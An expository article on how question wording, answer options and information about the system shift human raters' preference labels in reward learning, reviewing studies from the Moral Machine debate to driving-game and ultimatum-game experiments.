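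The fall from 50% to 34% also suggests that the health instruction made participants want the foods less in general, beyond the changes in the two weights. Such a general drop cancels out when a rater compares two clips, but it might not if one option amounts to doing nothing, like a parked car or a chatbot that refuses to answer. A safety reminder could then favour inaction more than the weights alone would predict, although the food experiment did not test comparisons.

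The scans are some evidence that the instruction changed how people valued the food, and not only what they reported. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, rose with how much participants wanted a food, and the strength of this link did not differ significantly between instructions. Under the health instruction, the activity became more responsive to healthiness, and it tended to change most in the people whose choices changed most. The team's account of which other brain regions drive this is less certain, because the top-ranked of the eight models they compared had only a 25% probability of being the best.

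Thirty-three people is a small sample, and all of them saw all three instructions, so they could guess what the researchers expected. They had a reason not to simply choose as expected, because they might have to eat the food, but only one choice in 180 counted. *Health and Pleasure in Consumers' Dietary Food Choices* describes another brain-imaging experiment, in which people chose more healthily when researchers directed their attention to healthy food, whether they had to think about its healthiness or its taste.

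### Changing the answers on offer

The Moral Machine was an online survey in which millions of people decided whom a self-driving car should kill when it could not save everyone. The results suggested that people wanted cars to spare the young over the old, women over men and people of high status over people of low status. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) objected that the survey made people choose a victim and gave them no way to say that age, sex and status shouldn't matter.

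Researchers randomly assigned 2,352 people in the United States and Britain to one of two sets of answer options about whom a self-driving car should save. One group had to choose which of two kinds of people the car should kill, and 87.7% of them chose to save women over men. The other group could also say that the car should treat both kinds equally. In that group, 97.9% chose equal treatment for men and women, and about 80% chose it for children and elderly people. Equal treatment was the most common answer in every comparison except the one between saving more people and saving fewer.

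A reward model would learn very different scores from these two forms. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, 87.7% corresponds to a score almost two points higher for saving women. If a developer recorded "treat equally" as a tie, the second group's answers would produce a difference of less than 0.05 points.

The Moral Machine team (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) argued in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that Bigman and Gray's own wording had contributed to their result. They pointed out that the first two answers included the word "kill", while the third mentioned only treating lives equally. One could describe the same policy as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately, which sounds much worse.

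Bigman and Gray had partly tested this in a second study of 843 Americans, where the third answer was that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. On half of the questions, support for equality was 16 to 27 points lower than in the first study, though some of that drop may come from the second study's use of a convenience sample of online workers. Most people still wanted the car to ignore gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), but 53.1% wanted it to spare people who obeyed the law over people who broke it. The first study's wording of the third answer probably exaggerated support for equality, but it can't explain all of that support.

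Awad and colleagues also had data from 585,531 users who set sliders to show how much each feature should matter, with equal treatment at the midpoint. Users still strongly preferred saving younger people and saving more people. For gender and fitness, the most common setting was equality, as in Bigman and Gray's studies. The slider results clearly conflicted with the original survey only on social status, where users who had favoured high-status people in the scenarios set the slider to equality.

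The sliders could also bias answers, because each one started at an estimate based on the user's earlier answers, and people's estimates tend to stay close to a number they have just seen. This tendency, called anchoring, was another of the ten effects that Klein and colleagues reproduced. Anchoring may partly explain why users still favored the young when they answered with sliders.

According to Awad and colleagues, people may have one stable set of preferences that the methods measure differently, or their preferences may be fragmented, inconsistent and not yet settled.

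### Missing opinions and constructed preferences

Psychologists and political scientists have two main explanations for unstable answers. In 1964, Converse found that on several political issues, people's answers to the same question at different times were only weakly related. He concluded that many people had no opinion and answered anyway. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues add that people may answer to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. They also note that results change dramatically when a survey offers "I don't know", the kind of answer that Christiano and colleagues discouraged.

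The other explanation, which Slovic set out in 1995, is that people construct a preference while answering, from whatever considerations seem relevant. A constructed preference reflects things the person cares about, but another wording might have brought other considerations to mind.

The two explanations can predict the same labels. Suppose that two groups of raters each choose clip A over clip B 75% of the time. In the first group, everyone forms a preference on the spot, and the considerations that come to mind favour A three times out of four. In the second group, half the raters firmly prefer A, and the other half have no preference and choose at random. The reward model scores A 1.1 points above B in both cases.

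Asking everyone the same question again would distinguish the two groups. In the first, where each rater has a 75% chance of choosing A, 62.5% would give the same answer twice (0.75² + 0.25²). In the second, 75% would, because half the raters firmly prefer A and always repeat their answer, while the other half toss a coin and repeat theirs half the time. A new wording that draws attention to B's strengths would also move the first group towards B, but 75% of the second would still choose A, since the firm raters would keep their preference and a coin toss doesn't depend on the question.

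Classic wording experiments fit construction better, because the answers moved in a particular direction. If people answered at random, support for a ban would be about the same under "allow" and "forbid". If they tended to say yes when unsure, support for a ban would be higher under "forbid", but Rugg found the opposite. A tendency to say no could produce his gap, though, so his experiment alone doesn't settle the matter. Real groups probably also contain people of both kinds.

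Ghafouri and colleagues, who have looked for such inconsistency in AI preference data, admit that non-attitudes and constructed preferences overlap strongly, but they separate them by the content being rated. If someone gives wildly different ratings to a routine greeting, there was probably nothing to have a preference about. If her ratings vary on a question with several reasonable considerations, she is probably constructing a preference as she answers. The researchers recommend excluding non-attitudes or giving them less weight, but improving the question when preferences are constructed. A developer who simply removed inconsistent raters would also lose people whose answers varied because the question was hard.

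### From survey respondents to raters

A rater comparing two clips of robots has more evidence than someone answering a survey question about speeches against democracy. If one robot walks and the other falls over, changing a verb in the instructions is unlikely to affect her choice. Ghafouri and colleagues expect more problems when raters judge political neutrality, harmfulness or emotional support.

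Concrete options do not remove the problem, however. In the Caltech experiment, the foods were real and mostly familiar, and participants might have to eat what they chose, but the health instruction still changed their choices. Practice did not obviously prevent this either, since the effect appeared over 180 choices with an instruction that kept changing.

An emphasis on safety could affect raters more than the health instruction affected participants in the food study. Those participants were told to choose what they preferred, whereas raters are doing a job, and a rater who reads that safety comes first has reason to treat this as a rule. Part of the effect would be obedience rather than a change in what raters value. The labels would still show a developer how well behaviour follows the rule, but they would be misleading if the developer later treated them as what people want.

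The effect of the available answers should carry over most directly, because raters cannot record a tie if the form doesn't offer one. Developers use both scores and direct choices, so differences between the two are also plausible. The effects of small wording changes, such as adding "the freedom", are harder to predict. Long guidelines and training may make the relevant considerations so obvious that an extra word has no effect, much as it had less effect on highly educated people. But if a company's raters come from several countries, a word like "freedom" may influence some of them more than others.

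None of these experiments tested people who were rating AI behaviour under an employer's instructions. The closest participants were 1,000 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, who made up one of Klein and colleagues' 36 samples. They were paid to take part in a psychology study and had no guidelines to follow and no supervisor checking their answers.

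## Experiments that change only the question

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues have run the most direct test so far of whether the wording of a question changes the preferences used to train an AI. They showed separate groups of people the same pairs of paths from a simple driving game, asked each group a different question, and learned a reward from each group's answers. They published the work in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, after adding experiments to the first version from 2025.

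A reward-learning algorithm assumes that people compare clips in a particular way, and the team wanted to know whether a well-chosen question could make them do so. They considered three ways of comparing clips, each based on a different number.

### Three ways to score a path

Suppose a vehicle moves across a grid. It loses 1 point for each move, gains 1 point the first time it reaches a coin, and gains 50 points for reaching the goal, which ends the game. The vehicle starts five moves from the goal, so the best score it can get is 45. A rater watches two clips of three moves each. On the coin path, the vehicle collects two coins but ends six moves from the goal. On the straight path, it ends two moves from the goal.

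Christiano and colleagues assumed that raters compare clips by partial return, the total reward in each clip, and most later work assumes the same. The partial return is −1 for the coin path and −3 for the straight path.

Regret is how much the vehicle's decisions cost it compared with the best possible play. If V is the highest score still available from a position, and every move has a certain result, then

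$$\text{regret} = V(\text{start}) - \big[\text{partial return} + V(\text{end})\big]$$

| Path | Partial return | Best score still available at the end | Best possible total | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin path | −1 | 44 | 43 | 2 |
| Straight path | −3 | 48 | 45 | 0 |

The two measures favour opposite paths. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a rater who goes by partial return has an 88% chance of choosing the coin path, while one who goes by regret has a 12% chance. They can disagree even if both understand the game perfectly, because the first is judging what happened in the clip and the second is judging whether the driver chose well.

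A learning algorithm that gets this wrong can infer incorrect point values. Suppose raters choose the coin path because it has the better partial return, but the algorithm interprets their labels as judgments about regret. For the coin path to be the better decision, a coin would have to be worth more than twice the points lost on a move, when the two are actually equal. The learned reward would then overvalue coins, even though no rater did.

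The third measure, change in expected return, is the partial return plus V at the end, minus V at the start. When moves have certain results, this is simply regret with the sign reversed, so the two always favour the same path. They can disagree when luck is involved. Suppose the vehicle is three moves from the goal and enters a tunnel that works only once. It has an equal chance of coming out one move from the goal or nine moves away. Entering is a bad decision, because it costs a move and leads to a total of 44 on average, while driving on guarantees 47. But suppose the clip shows the vehicle coming out one move from the goal:

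| One-move clip | Partial return | Regret | Change in expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enters the tunnel and gets lucky | −1 | 3 | +1 |
| Drives one move towards the goal | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The clips are equal by partial return, but driving on is better by regret, and the lucky gamble is better by change in expected return. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues similarly point out that winning a lottery is better than losing, but buying a ticket can still be a mistake.

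### Three questions about the same paths

In the experiment's game, players also lost 2 points per move on brick roads, an extra point for roadblocks, and 50 points for hitting a sheep, which ended the game. Participants, recruited through the online platform Prolific, learned these rules by playing. They then compared 50 pairs of paths from a map. The two paths in each pair began at the same place, and most paths consisted of three random moves.

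One group answered the neutral question, "Which path do you prefer?" A second group answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", which the researchers hoped would direct people to partial return. A third group answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?", which the researchers meant to encourage people to consider regret. The researchers chose the last two wordings by voting among themselves. Rejected candidates included "Which path is more likely to be taken by an expert?"

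Each group of nine people gave between 434 and 442 usable answers after the researchers dropped every "can't tell". The researchers then counted how often people chose the path that each measure favoured. The neutral group agreed with partial return 54.8% of the time and the "immediate outcomes" group 65.2%, a statistically significant difference. The "decision-making" question had no detectable effect. Agreement with regret was 69.9% under the neutral question and 68.7% under this one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues list this in their summary as a non-significant movement in the intended direction, but the percentage fell slightly. A separate test of how probable each measure made the answers did show a tiny movement in the intended direction (p = 0.685).

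People may already judge paths largely by regret, which could partly explain the difference. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), an earlier study of the same delivery game, found that with small sets of human answers, a learner that assumed regret produced near-optimal driving more often than one that assumed partial return. With large sets, both assumptions worked. If people were already thinking about good decisions, asking about decision-making would add little, much as the taste instruction added little in the food experiment.

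The game's tutorial may also have made the "immediate outcomes" question more effective. It showed all three groups a running "score so far", which is the partial return, and explained what it meant. None of the groups learned an equivalent name for regret. The second group could therefore connect its question to a number it already knew, which raters of real driving or chatbot answers usually couldn't do. Even so, the second group did not judge by partial return alone. The researchers' plots of the answers suggest that where the vehicle ended up still influenced people's choices under every question.

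### From nine people's answers to a driving policy

The researchers then tested whether the changed labels led to better driving. They divided each group's answers into training sets of various sizes, learned a reward from each set, and computed the best policy for that reward. They measured each policy by its average score under the game's real rules, scaled so that random driving gets 0 and the best possible driving gets 1. They called scores above 0.9 near-optimal.

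When the learner assumed the measure that a new question was meant to encourage, that question produced near-optimal driving more often than the neutral question did. This was true of both new questions. It is the experiment's only direct evidence that wording affects a trained system, and it is weak. The researchers judged the difference by looking at graphs, without running a significance test. They reshuffled the answers ten times to make more training sets, but all the answers came from the same nine people per group. The improvement after the "decision-making" question is also hard to explain, because that question had not detectably changed how well the labels fitted regret.

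The statistical tests on the labels have a related problem, because they treat each answer as a separate piece of evidence. Answers from one person tend to resemble each other, so 437 answers from nine people provide less evidence than 437 answers from 437 people. If 5% of the variation in agreement with partial return came from differences between people, the uncertainty about each group's percentage would be about 1.8 times as large as the usual calculation gives. The ten-point gap would shrink from 3.2 standard errors to 1.7, less than the two or so that researchers normally require. The 5% is an assumption, and the calculation ignores that the groups saw the same pairs. The team has released its data, so others could check by treating each person as one observation.

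The researchers also excluded 33 of the 60 participants they recruited, either for failing a test of the rules or for choosing a path that ended at a sheep over one that didn't. The shares were similar across groups, with 11 of 20 excluded under the neutral question, 9 of 18 under "immediate outcomes" and 13 of 22 under "decision-making". However, participants took the test after answering the question under study, and the sheep check used those answers, so the wording could have affected who was excluded. The team had wanted ten people per group but could not find a tenth who passed in the "decision-making" group before the pool of available participants might have changed.

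Everyone learned the points before the comparisons began, so the researchers knew which reward the algorithm was supposed to recover. A developer who asks people about their own preferences has no known reward to check the results against. None of the questions mentioned safety, so we can learn little from the experiment about how raters would respond to a reminder that safety comes first. But a question can be clear and relevant and still have no measurable effect on the labels, as happened with the one about decision-making.

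### The same game with random tunnels

In a later experiment, the researchers added tunnels that moved the vehicle to another tunnel at random. Entering one made sense when the vehicle was far from the goal but not when it was close. Regret and change in expected return could now favour different paths, and the researchers tried to steer people towards each of them.

Three groups of ten people each answered a different question. One group again answered "Which path do you prefer?", and another answered the question about decision-making. The third answered "Which path do you prefer to start with?", which the team intended to make people consider the points collected and where the vehicle ended up, both of which count toward change in expected return.

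Neither new question significantly moved people towards its target. Agreement with change in expected return rose from 67.8% to 69.4% under the "start with" question, and agreement with regret fell from 65.9% to 61.2% under the "decision-making" question. But in a test of how well regret predicted the labels, the "start with" question significantly shifted them towards regret, which the researchers had not intended.

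That question differs from the neutral one only in the phrase "to start with". If the effect is real, those three words changed how people judged the paths, in a way the experts who added them did not predict. But it may not be, because the researchers had not planned this comparison and the test again treated answers from the same person as independent. The results for learned rewards were also mixed. Rewards learned from the "start with" answers led to near-optimal driving more often than those from the neutral answers when the learning algorithm assumed that people judged paths by change in expected return. The "decision-making" answers helped with larger training sets, but did no better, and sometimes worse, with smaller ones.

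### Showing people the number or teaching them to use it

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tried two stronger ways of influencing people. In one experiment, 39 people saw each path's partial return on screen, 43 saw its regret, and a control group of 42 saw neither. Nobody told participants to use the numbers, and all three groups answered "Which shows better behavior?" In the other, the researchers taught people to calculate one of the measures and choose by it, with ten people in each group. They then repeated the training experiment but had people judge paths in a new game.

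The table compares these experiments with the ones on wording. Agreement is the share of answers that matched the path favoured by the target measure.

| Change from the control group | Target measure | Agreement, control | Agreement, changed | Near-optimal driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question: "immediate outcomes" | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% | More often |
| Question: "decision-making" | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% | More often |
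| Question with tunnels: "start with" | Change in expected return | 67.8% | 69.4% | More often |
| Question with tunnels: "decision-making" | Regret | 65.9% | 61.2% | Mixed |
| Number on screen | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% | More often |
| Number on screen | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% | More often |
| Training | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% | Less often |
| Training | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% | More often |
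| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% | More often |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% | More often |

Displaying the number had a much larger effect than any of the questions, but a developer normally couldn't display it, because calculating it requires the reward the developer is trying to learn. People also don't always follow a displayed score. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes a robotics study in which five volunteers could see each clip's total reward while they compared movements. For one ambiguous pair, most preferred the clip with the lower total, because a movement can score well and still look clumsy. The volunteers had the total only as a reference for hard cases, whereas participants in the delivery game had just learned that the goal was to earn points.

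Training also worked, but it changed the question people were asked. People trained in partial return were asked "which path has the highest score so far?", and people trained in regret were asked which path had the highest "biggest possible final score". The control group was still asked which path it preferred. We therefore can't separate the effect of several rounds of practice from the effect of a question that names exactly what to compare. The researchers did not test the explicit questions on untrained people, which would have helped separate the two.

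Training also led people to label paths using rules they did not fully accept. After training, participants taught to use partial return rated how often they agreed that the better path was always the one with the higher score so far. They averaged 4.2 on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), while those taught to use regret averaged 6.3 on the equivalent question. Yet both groups followed their rule about three-quarters of the time.

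### Better-fitting labels and worse driving

Training people to use partial return made their labels fit the learner's assumption much better, but those labels produced near-optimal driving less often than the control group's. The researchers attribute this mainly to information that the pairs could not provide.

Suppose the learned reward gives every move 2 points too many. Two three-move clips each gain 6 extra points, so the difference between them stays the same and the reward predicts every label as well as before. But a move that should lose 1 point now gains 1, so the vehicle scores highest by driving around forever and never reaching the goal. Comparing a clip that ends early with one that continues can expose the error, because the shorter clip gains fewer extra points. Only 72 of the 500 pairs made this comparison. In the experiment that displayed the numbers, the researchers had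 chosen pairs to solve this problem.

To test the explanation, they added 50 artificial comparisons, each between a path that reached the goal early and one that was still going after three moves. Partial-return learning then produced near-optimal driving more often from every group's labels, which suggests that the lack of such comparisons was at least part of the problem.

Labels based on regret may avoid the problem even when the learner assumes partial return. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite earlier work showing that this mismatch can produce a reward that scores each move by how good a choice it is, and a policy that follows such scores can still drive well. They suggest this may explain why partial-return learning worked well on the labels from people trained in regret.

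This result is hard to reconcile with the "immediate outcomes" experiment, which used the same kind of pairs. A ten-point rise in agreement with partial return seemed to improve driving in that experiment, but a rise of almost 22 points made it worse here. Each group had so few people that either result could be due in large part to chance. Even when changing a question makes the labels fit the algorithm's assumption better, a developer still has to check how the trained system behaves.

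The training in regret also failed to carry over to a new game. After learning the method in the delivery game, participants judged a game with different points, in which a spaceship travels to Earth past asteroids. People trained in partial return still followed it, but those trained in regret followed regret no more than the control group did. The researchers suspect fatigue, since the regret group reported more difficulty concentrating than the partial-return group and less confidence in their calculations. There was also less room for improvement, because the control group already agreed with regret 72.9% of the time. The regret-trained group's labels produced better driving than the control group's, even though they fitted regret no better.

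### Pointing raters to one feature

No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment on questions, but Merker, Walker and Bobu tested something similar in *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), using a simulated robot arm carrying a mug of coffee. Twelve participants learned that the robot should keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, and keep away from a laptop and a person. They compared pairs of movements and clicked the one they preferred. In some rounds, the instructions added that the robot was uncertain about one feature, such as its distance to the person, and asked participants to focus on that feature.

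The added request helped the system recover the intended reward more accurately after ten comparisons. The analysis compared each participant's results across conditions, so it did not count one person's answers as if they came from many independent people. Participants also found the comparisons easier with the request.

The experiment did not isolate the effect on people's answers, though, because the system also took the request into account when it learned from them. For a question q, its model of a rater's score was

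$$S_q(x) = \sum_{l} \beta_l(q)\, w_l\, \phi_l(x)$$

Here φ is a feature of the movement, such as the distance to the person, w is how much the rater cares about it, and β is how much attention she pays to it under that question. As in the earlier formal account, the person's own weight is multiplied by the question's influence. The system gave every feature the same β when there was no request, and set β to zero for all but the named feature when there was one. It also used these values to choose the next pair, so participants saw different pairs with and without the request. The improvement could have come from different answers, a better interpretation of them, better-chosen pairs, or all three.

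The study shows how a developer can include the question, which the standard three-part record leaves out, in the reward model. However, Merker and colleagues assumed the values of β rather than measuring them. Their model also treats people as ignoring every feature except the named one. At least some participants probably didn't, since one was unsure how much to prioritise that feature over the others and another liked balancing the features.

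Their simulations also show a drawback of focusing raters on one feature. The simulated raters considered only the feature named in the request. When the robot's earlier training had neglected just one feature, it learned about that feature quickly from their answers, but its performance peaked after a few comparisons and then declined. The answers contained no information about how to balance this feature against the others. Similarly, if raters watching the car and the cyclist were told to consider only safety, their answers would show which pass is safer, but not how long the car should wait for a little more safety.

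For language models, partial return and regret often favour the same answer. If a clip is one complete answer to a prompt, there is no later position to consider. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect their methods to be more useful for training language models on tasks with many steps. A question could still change how raters weigh accuracy, tone or safety within a single answer, but the delivery game did not test this.

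## Experiments that change what raters are told about the system

Instructions can also describe the system being trained, and that description can change which behaviour a sensible rater prefers. In the delivery game, none of the questions mentioned how well the vehicle could drive.

*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff edge or a longer road well away from it. The cliff road is better for a car that can follow it exactly and keep driving well afterwards. A less capable car may go over the edge, so it should take the longer road.

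The rater's opinion of the car can greatly affect her choice. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the cliff road loses 2 points for time, the inland road loses 4, and going over the edge loses another 50. If the rater thinks the car has a 1% chance of going over, the cliff road loses 2.5 points on average, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives her an 82% chance of choosing it. If she cares just as much about time and safety but thinks the chance is 10%, the cliff road loses 7 points on average, and she chooses it only 5% of the time.

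If raters overestimate a clumsy car, their labels will train it to take a road it can't handle, and if they underestimate a good one, it will waste time on the inland road.

### Adding beliefs to the preference model

Regret compares each decision with the best possible play. Dandekar and colleagues replace the perfect driver with whatever driver the rater has in mind, b. They give each clip a score G:

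$$G(\text{clip}) = \sum_t \gamma^t \big[\,Q^b(s_t, a_t) - V^b(s_t)\,\big]$$

Here s is the car's situation at moment t and a is the action it takes. V is the average total reward driver b would collect from that situation, and Q is the average total if the car takes the action shown and then drives as b would. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The Bradley-Terry formula then applies to the gap between two clips' scores, multiplied by a number α that is higher for raters who follow their own scores more consistently.

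If b is a perfect driver, this becomes the regret model. If each clip in the cliff example showed only the turn onto one of the roads, V would be the same for both clips and cancel out, so the rater's choice would depend on how she thinks the car will drive after the turn.

The researchers also define the ideal belief for raters as the one whose labels lead to the best trained policy, given the clips available. Raters should assume perfect driving if there are unlimited error-free labels and the agent can learn any policy. If labels are few or the agent is limited, assuming less than perfect driving may lead to a better policy.

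Dandekar and colleagues then prove a limit on the damage from a wrong belief. Let δ be the error in the value that a rater gives to one action in one situation, compared with the ideal belief. If J is the average total reward that a policy collects, then

$$J(\text{trained on her labels}) \;\ge\; J(\text{trained on ideal labels}) - \frac{\delta}{1 - \gamma}$$

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the rater overrates one action by 2 points. The trained policy then loses at most 2 ÷ 0.1 = 20 points. That is the total loss from making the same two-point mistake at every step forever, since the discount weights 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on add up to 10. A more detailed bound accounts for how often the mistake comes up. If the situation where it occurs makes up 5% of the policy's discounted time, the loss is at most 1 point.

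The proof assumes that each clip shows one action, that raters always choose the action they value more, and that training produces a policy that matches every label. It also assumes that the policy stores a separate choice for each situation. A neural network doesn't, so a mistaken label about one road could change how the car drives on others. The researchers extend the bound to inconsistent raters, but leave neural networks to future work.

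They also extend it to several mistakes by using the largest δ, but this works only if the rater misjudges at most one action in each situation. If she overrates the cliff road by 2 points and underrates the inland road by 2, she can choose the cliff road even when it is almost 4 points worse. A general misjudgement of the car's skill could easily affect how she values both roads.

### A simulated rater who misjudges the agent

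Dandekar and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation on a 7-by-7 grid. Reaching the goal earned the agent 200 points, and landing on either of two cliff squares on the straight line from the start to the goal lost it 200. The agent made a random move instead of its chosen one at a set rate, called noise. With noise of 0.3, it did so 30% of the time.

A simulated rater assumed the agent had a certain amount of noise and compared 100 random routes, judging them by the best policy for an agent with that much noise. An algorithm then trained the agent on the rater's labels, without a separate reward model. The table shows the average return for each combination of assumed and actual noise.

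| Noise the rater assumed | Actual noise 0 | Actual noise 0.1 | Actual noise 0.3 | Actual noise 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 0.1 | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 0.5 | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

When the actual noise was 0.5, the agent trained on preferences from a rater who knew this had a return of −7.36, while the agent trained on preferences from a rater who assumed no noise had a return of −8.45. The second agent had learned to walk close to the cliffs and often fell off. Correct beliefs also led to the highest returns at noise levels of 0 and 0.3, though at 0.3 the lead was barely larger than the margin of error.

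At an actual noise of 0.1, however, the correct belief produced 1.47, while assuming no noise produced 3.11. A belief closer to the actual noise didn't reliably help either. When the actual noise was 0.5, a rater who assumed 0.1 did worse than one who assumed none. These results don't contradict the theory, which defines the ideal belief by the policy it produces, but they show that an accurate description of an agent won't always produce the best training labels.

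### Showing people a crash before they compare clips

Dandekar and colleagues tested whether real people's beliefs affect their labels by recruiting 259 people to judge a self-driving car in a simulator. They randomly assigned them to three groups. One group first watched a video in which the car obeyed the law, avoided obstacles and overtook a slower car. Another first watched a video in which it drifted across lanes and crashed. The control group saw no video.

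All participants then compared 15 pairs of clips, all showing legal driving. The two clips in a pair covered the same route for the same length of time, but in one the car drove faster, in a way that could end badly if it made a mistake. In one pair, for example, the car overtook a slow driver in one clip and stayed behind in the other. Participants marked on a scale which clip they preferred and how confident they were.

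The researchers kept only the 146 people who passed two attention checks, in which they had to strongly prefer normal driving to a crash and to running a red light, with extreme confidence. They then randomly dropped eight to make the groups equal, leaving 138 in three groups of 46.

People who had seen the crash preferred the cautious clips more than people who had seen good driving. The difference among all three groups was significant (p = 0.033), as was the difference between the two video groups in a follow-up test (p = 0.015). The effect size (Cliff's delta) was 0.31, which the researchers call small. Leaving ties aside, a randomly chosen person from the crash group would have a stronger preference for the cautious clips than one from the good-driving group about two times in three. Neither video group differed significantly from the control group (p = 0.229 for the crash and 0.847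 for good driving).

The analysis avoids a weakness of the delivery game experiments by averaging each person's answers, so that each person counts once. But the averages include only answers given with extreme confidence. The researchers argue that unsure answers often come from people who are rushing or not paying attention, but the video could also affect confidence. For example, a rater might choose the cautious clip in eight pairs and the fast clip in seven, whichever video she saw. If the crash made her extremely confident about only the eight cautious choices, the analysis would count her as entirely cautious even though none of her answers had changed.

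It is also unclear how the video worked. After watching, participants wrote about which skills the car should learn, and the language model GPT-4 rated their comments for safety. Comments from the crash group scored lower, which suggests the video changed those participants' opinion of the car. But the video might also have made them care more about safety by reminding them how bad crashes are. The researchers could have tested this by showing another group a crash involving a different car.

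Dandekar and colleagues varied a video, and a vivid crash may affect people more than a line of text saying that the car sometimes leaves its lane. They also did not train a car on the participants' answers. The study is therefore moderate evidence that what raters see of a system changes their labels, but it doesn't show how much a written description would change them or whether a car trained on the changed labels would drive differently.

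### Telling people that their choices will train an AI

Researchers can also tell raters what their answers are for. Christiano and colleagues told their Atari raters that they were teaching an AI to play. A group at Washington University in St. Louis (WashU) has tested whether this knowledge changes people's choices, using the ultimatum game, a bargaining experiment in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. People often reject low offers as unfair, though someone who cared only about money would accept even $1.

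Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) analysed the choices of 213 people in the first experiment of *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*. Each person responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6, half supposedly from an AI and half from another person. The researchers told 110 participants that their choices would train an AI, which they would encounter in a later session. A webcam icon and the words "Offer used to train AI" reminded them of this during the game. The other 103 were told nothing about training.

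The people training an AI rejected offers of $3 or less more often than the control group did (p = 0.01), but treated higher offers about the same. They may have wanted the AI to make them better offers later. To test this, the researchers ran a second experiment with about 335 people and told one group that only other people would meet the AI. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as people who expected to meet the AI themselves, and both groups rejected them more often than the control group (p < 0.001). The reported statistics imply that acceptance of unfair offers fell by roughly 0.4 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.6 to 0.7 in the second.

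Rejecting an unfair offer cost participants little in these experiments. The researchers paid them 5% of their winnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer cost them 15 cents, and only if that round was chosen. Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that larger stakes might change the result. The researchers did not tell participants how the AI would learn, so participants had to guess what a rejection would teach it.

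*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments that found the same shift towards fairness. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024). Government Technology's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us* describes a version in which the researchers removed the webcam icon, in case participants were behaving better because they felt watched. Participants still gave up money to make the AI fairer. TRIADS, WashU's data science institute, reports a similar result when the researchers told participants that nobody in the study would meet the AI.

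The change also lasted. When participants returned two or three days later, the researchers told them that their choices would no longer train an AI, but those who had trained one in the first session kept playing as they had then. Treiman and colleagues conclude that the behaviour had become a habit, though some people may just have wanted to be consistent. In either case, a rater who moves to a new project may still be following the old project's instruction. An experimenter who gives the same people one instruction after another could also underestimate how much the instructions differ in their effects.

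In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) reversed the AI's role in three further experiments, so that it would learn to respond to offers. Some participants would later make offers to it. These participants could earn more in both sessions by accepting low offers, because this would teach the AI to accept low offers from them. They still rejected unfair offers, which the researchers take as a sign that people training an AI rely more on intuition about fairness than on calculation.

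People have to read the message for it to have an effect. In *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026), most participants agreed to let their choices train an AI, but most did not read the information about how this would work. Those who agreed without reading it played much like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read it rejected more unfair offers. A long explanation had about the same effect as a short one. Because participants chose whether to read the information, those who did may already have cared more about fairness. A set of labels could still mix answers from raters who read the stated purpose with answers from raters who skipped it, which would be another form of hidden context.

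Treiman and colleagues treat the change in behaviour as a bias that developers need to account for. That is right for a developer who wants to predict how people bargain for themselves, but one who wants to know how an AI should behave may prefer the answers from people who knew they were teaching one. Rejecting a $2 offer punishes a stingy partner in both versions of the game, and in the training version it also teaches the AI. The two groups therefore faced somewhat different decisions, even though they saw the same offers.

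Neither set of answers is always better. For example, Treiman told the St. Louis Post-Dispatch that people might drive especially carefully if they knew they were training a self-driving car. In St. Louis, where drivers often run short yellow lights, a car that learned from this careful driving might be more dangerous than one that drove like everyone else.

### Capability, purpose and values

An instruction can tell raters what the agent can do, what their answers are for, or what to value. These three kinds of instruction can produce the same labels for different reasons. In the cliff example, one instruction might tell the rater that the car drifts out of its lane, and another might tell her that safety comes first. The table uses invented numbers to show what she believes and values after reading each instruction.

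| Added to the instruction | Chance of going over the edge | Cost of going over | Chance she chooses the cliff road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% | 50 points | 82% |
| "This car sometimes drifts out of its lane" | 10% | 50 points | 5% |
| "Safety comes first" | 1% | 500 points | 5% |

The labels depend only on the chance of an accident multiplied by the points lost in one, which comes to 5 points with either added sentence. A reward model trained on these labels would score the inland road 3 points higher in both cases. Suppose engineers later fix the steering and the chance of going over the edge falls to 1%. The rater told about the drifting would now usually choose the cliff road, while the rater told that safety comes first would still avoid it. The reward model would keep sending the car inland in both cases, because training turned the first rater's low opinion of the old steering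 into a fixed penalty on the cliff road.

Telling raters the purpose of their answers can affect both their beliefs and their values. A rater might accept a 1% risk on her own trip but not want to teach every car to take it. She might also assume that a car still in training drives badly. Dandekar and colleagues relied on something like this effect on beliefs when they told their control group that the survey was meant to improve a self-driving car. They chose the wording so that people would think less about the clips and more about how a learning car might behave. Because the control group was told a purpose, it shows how people answer without a video but not how they would answer if no purpose were given.

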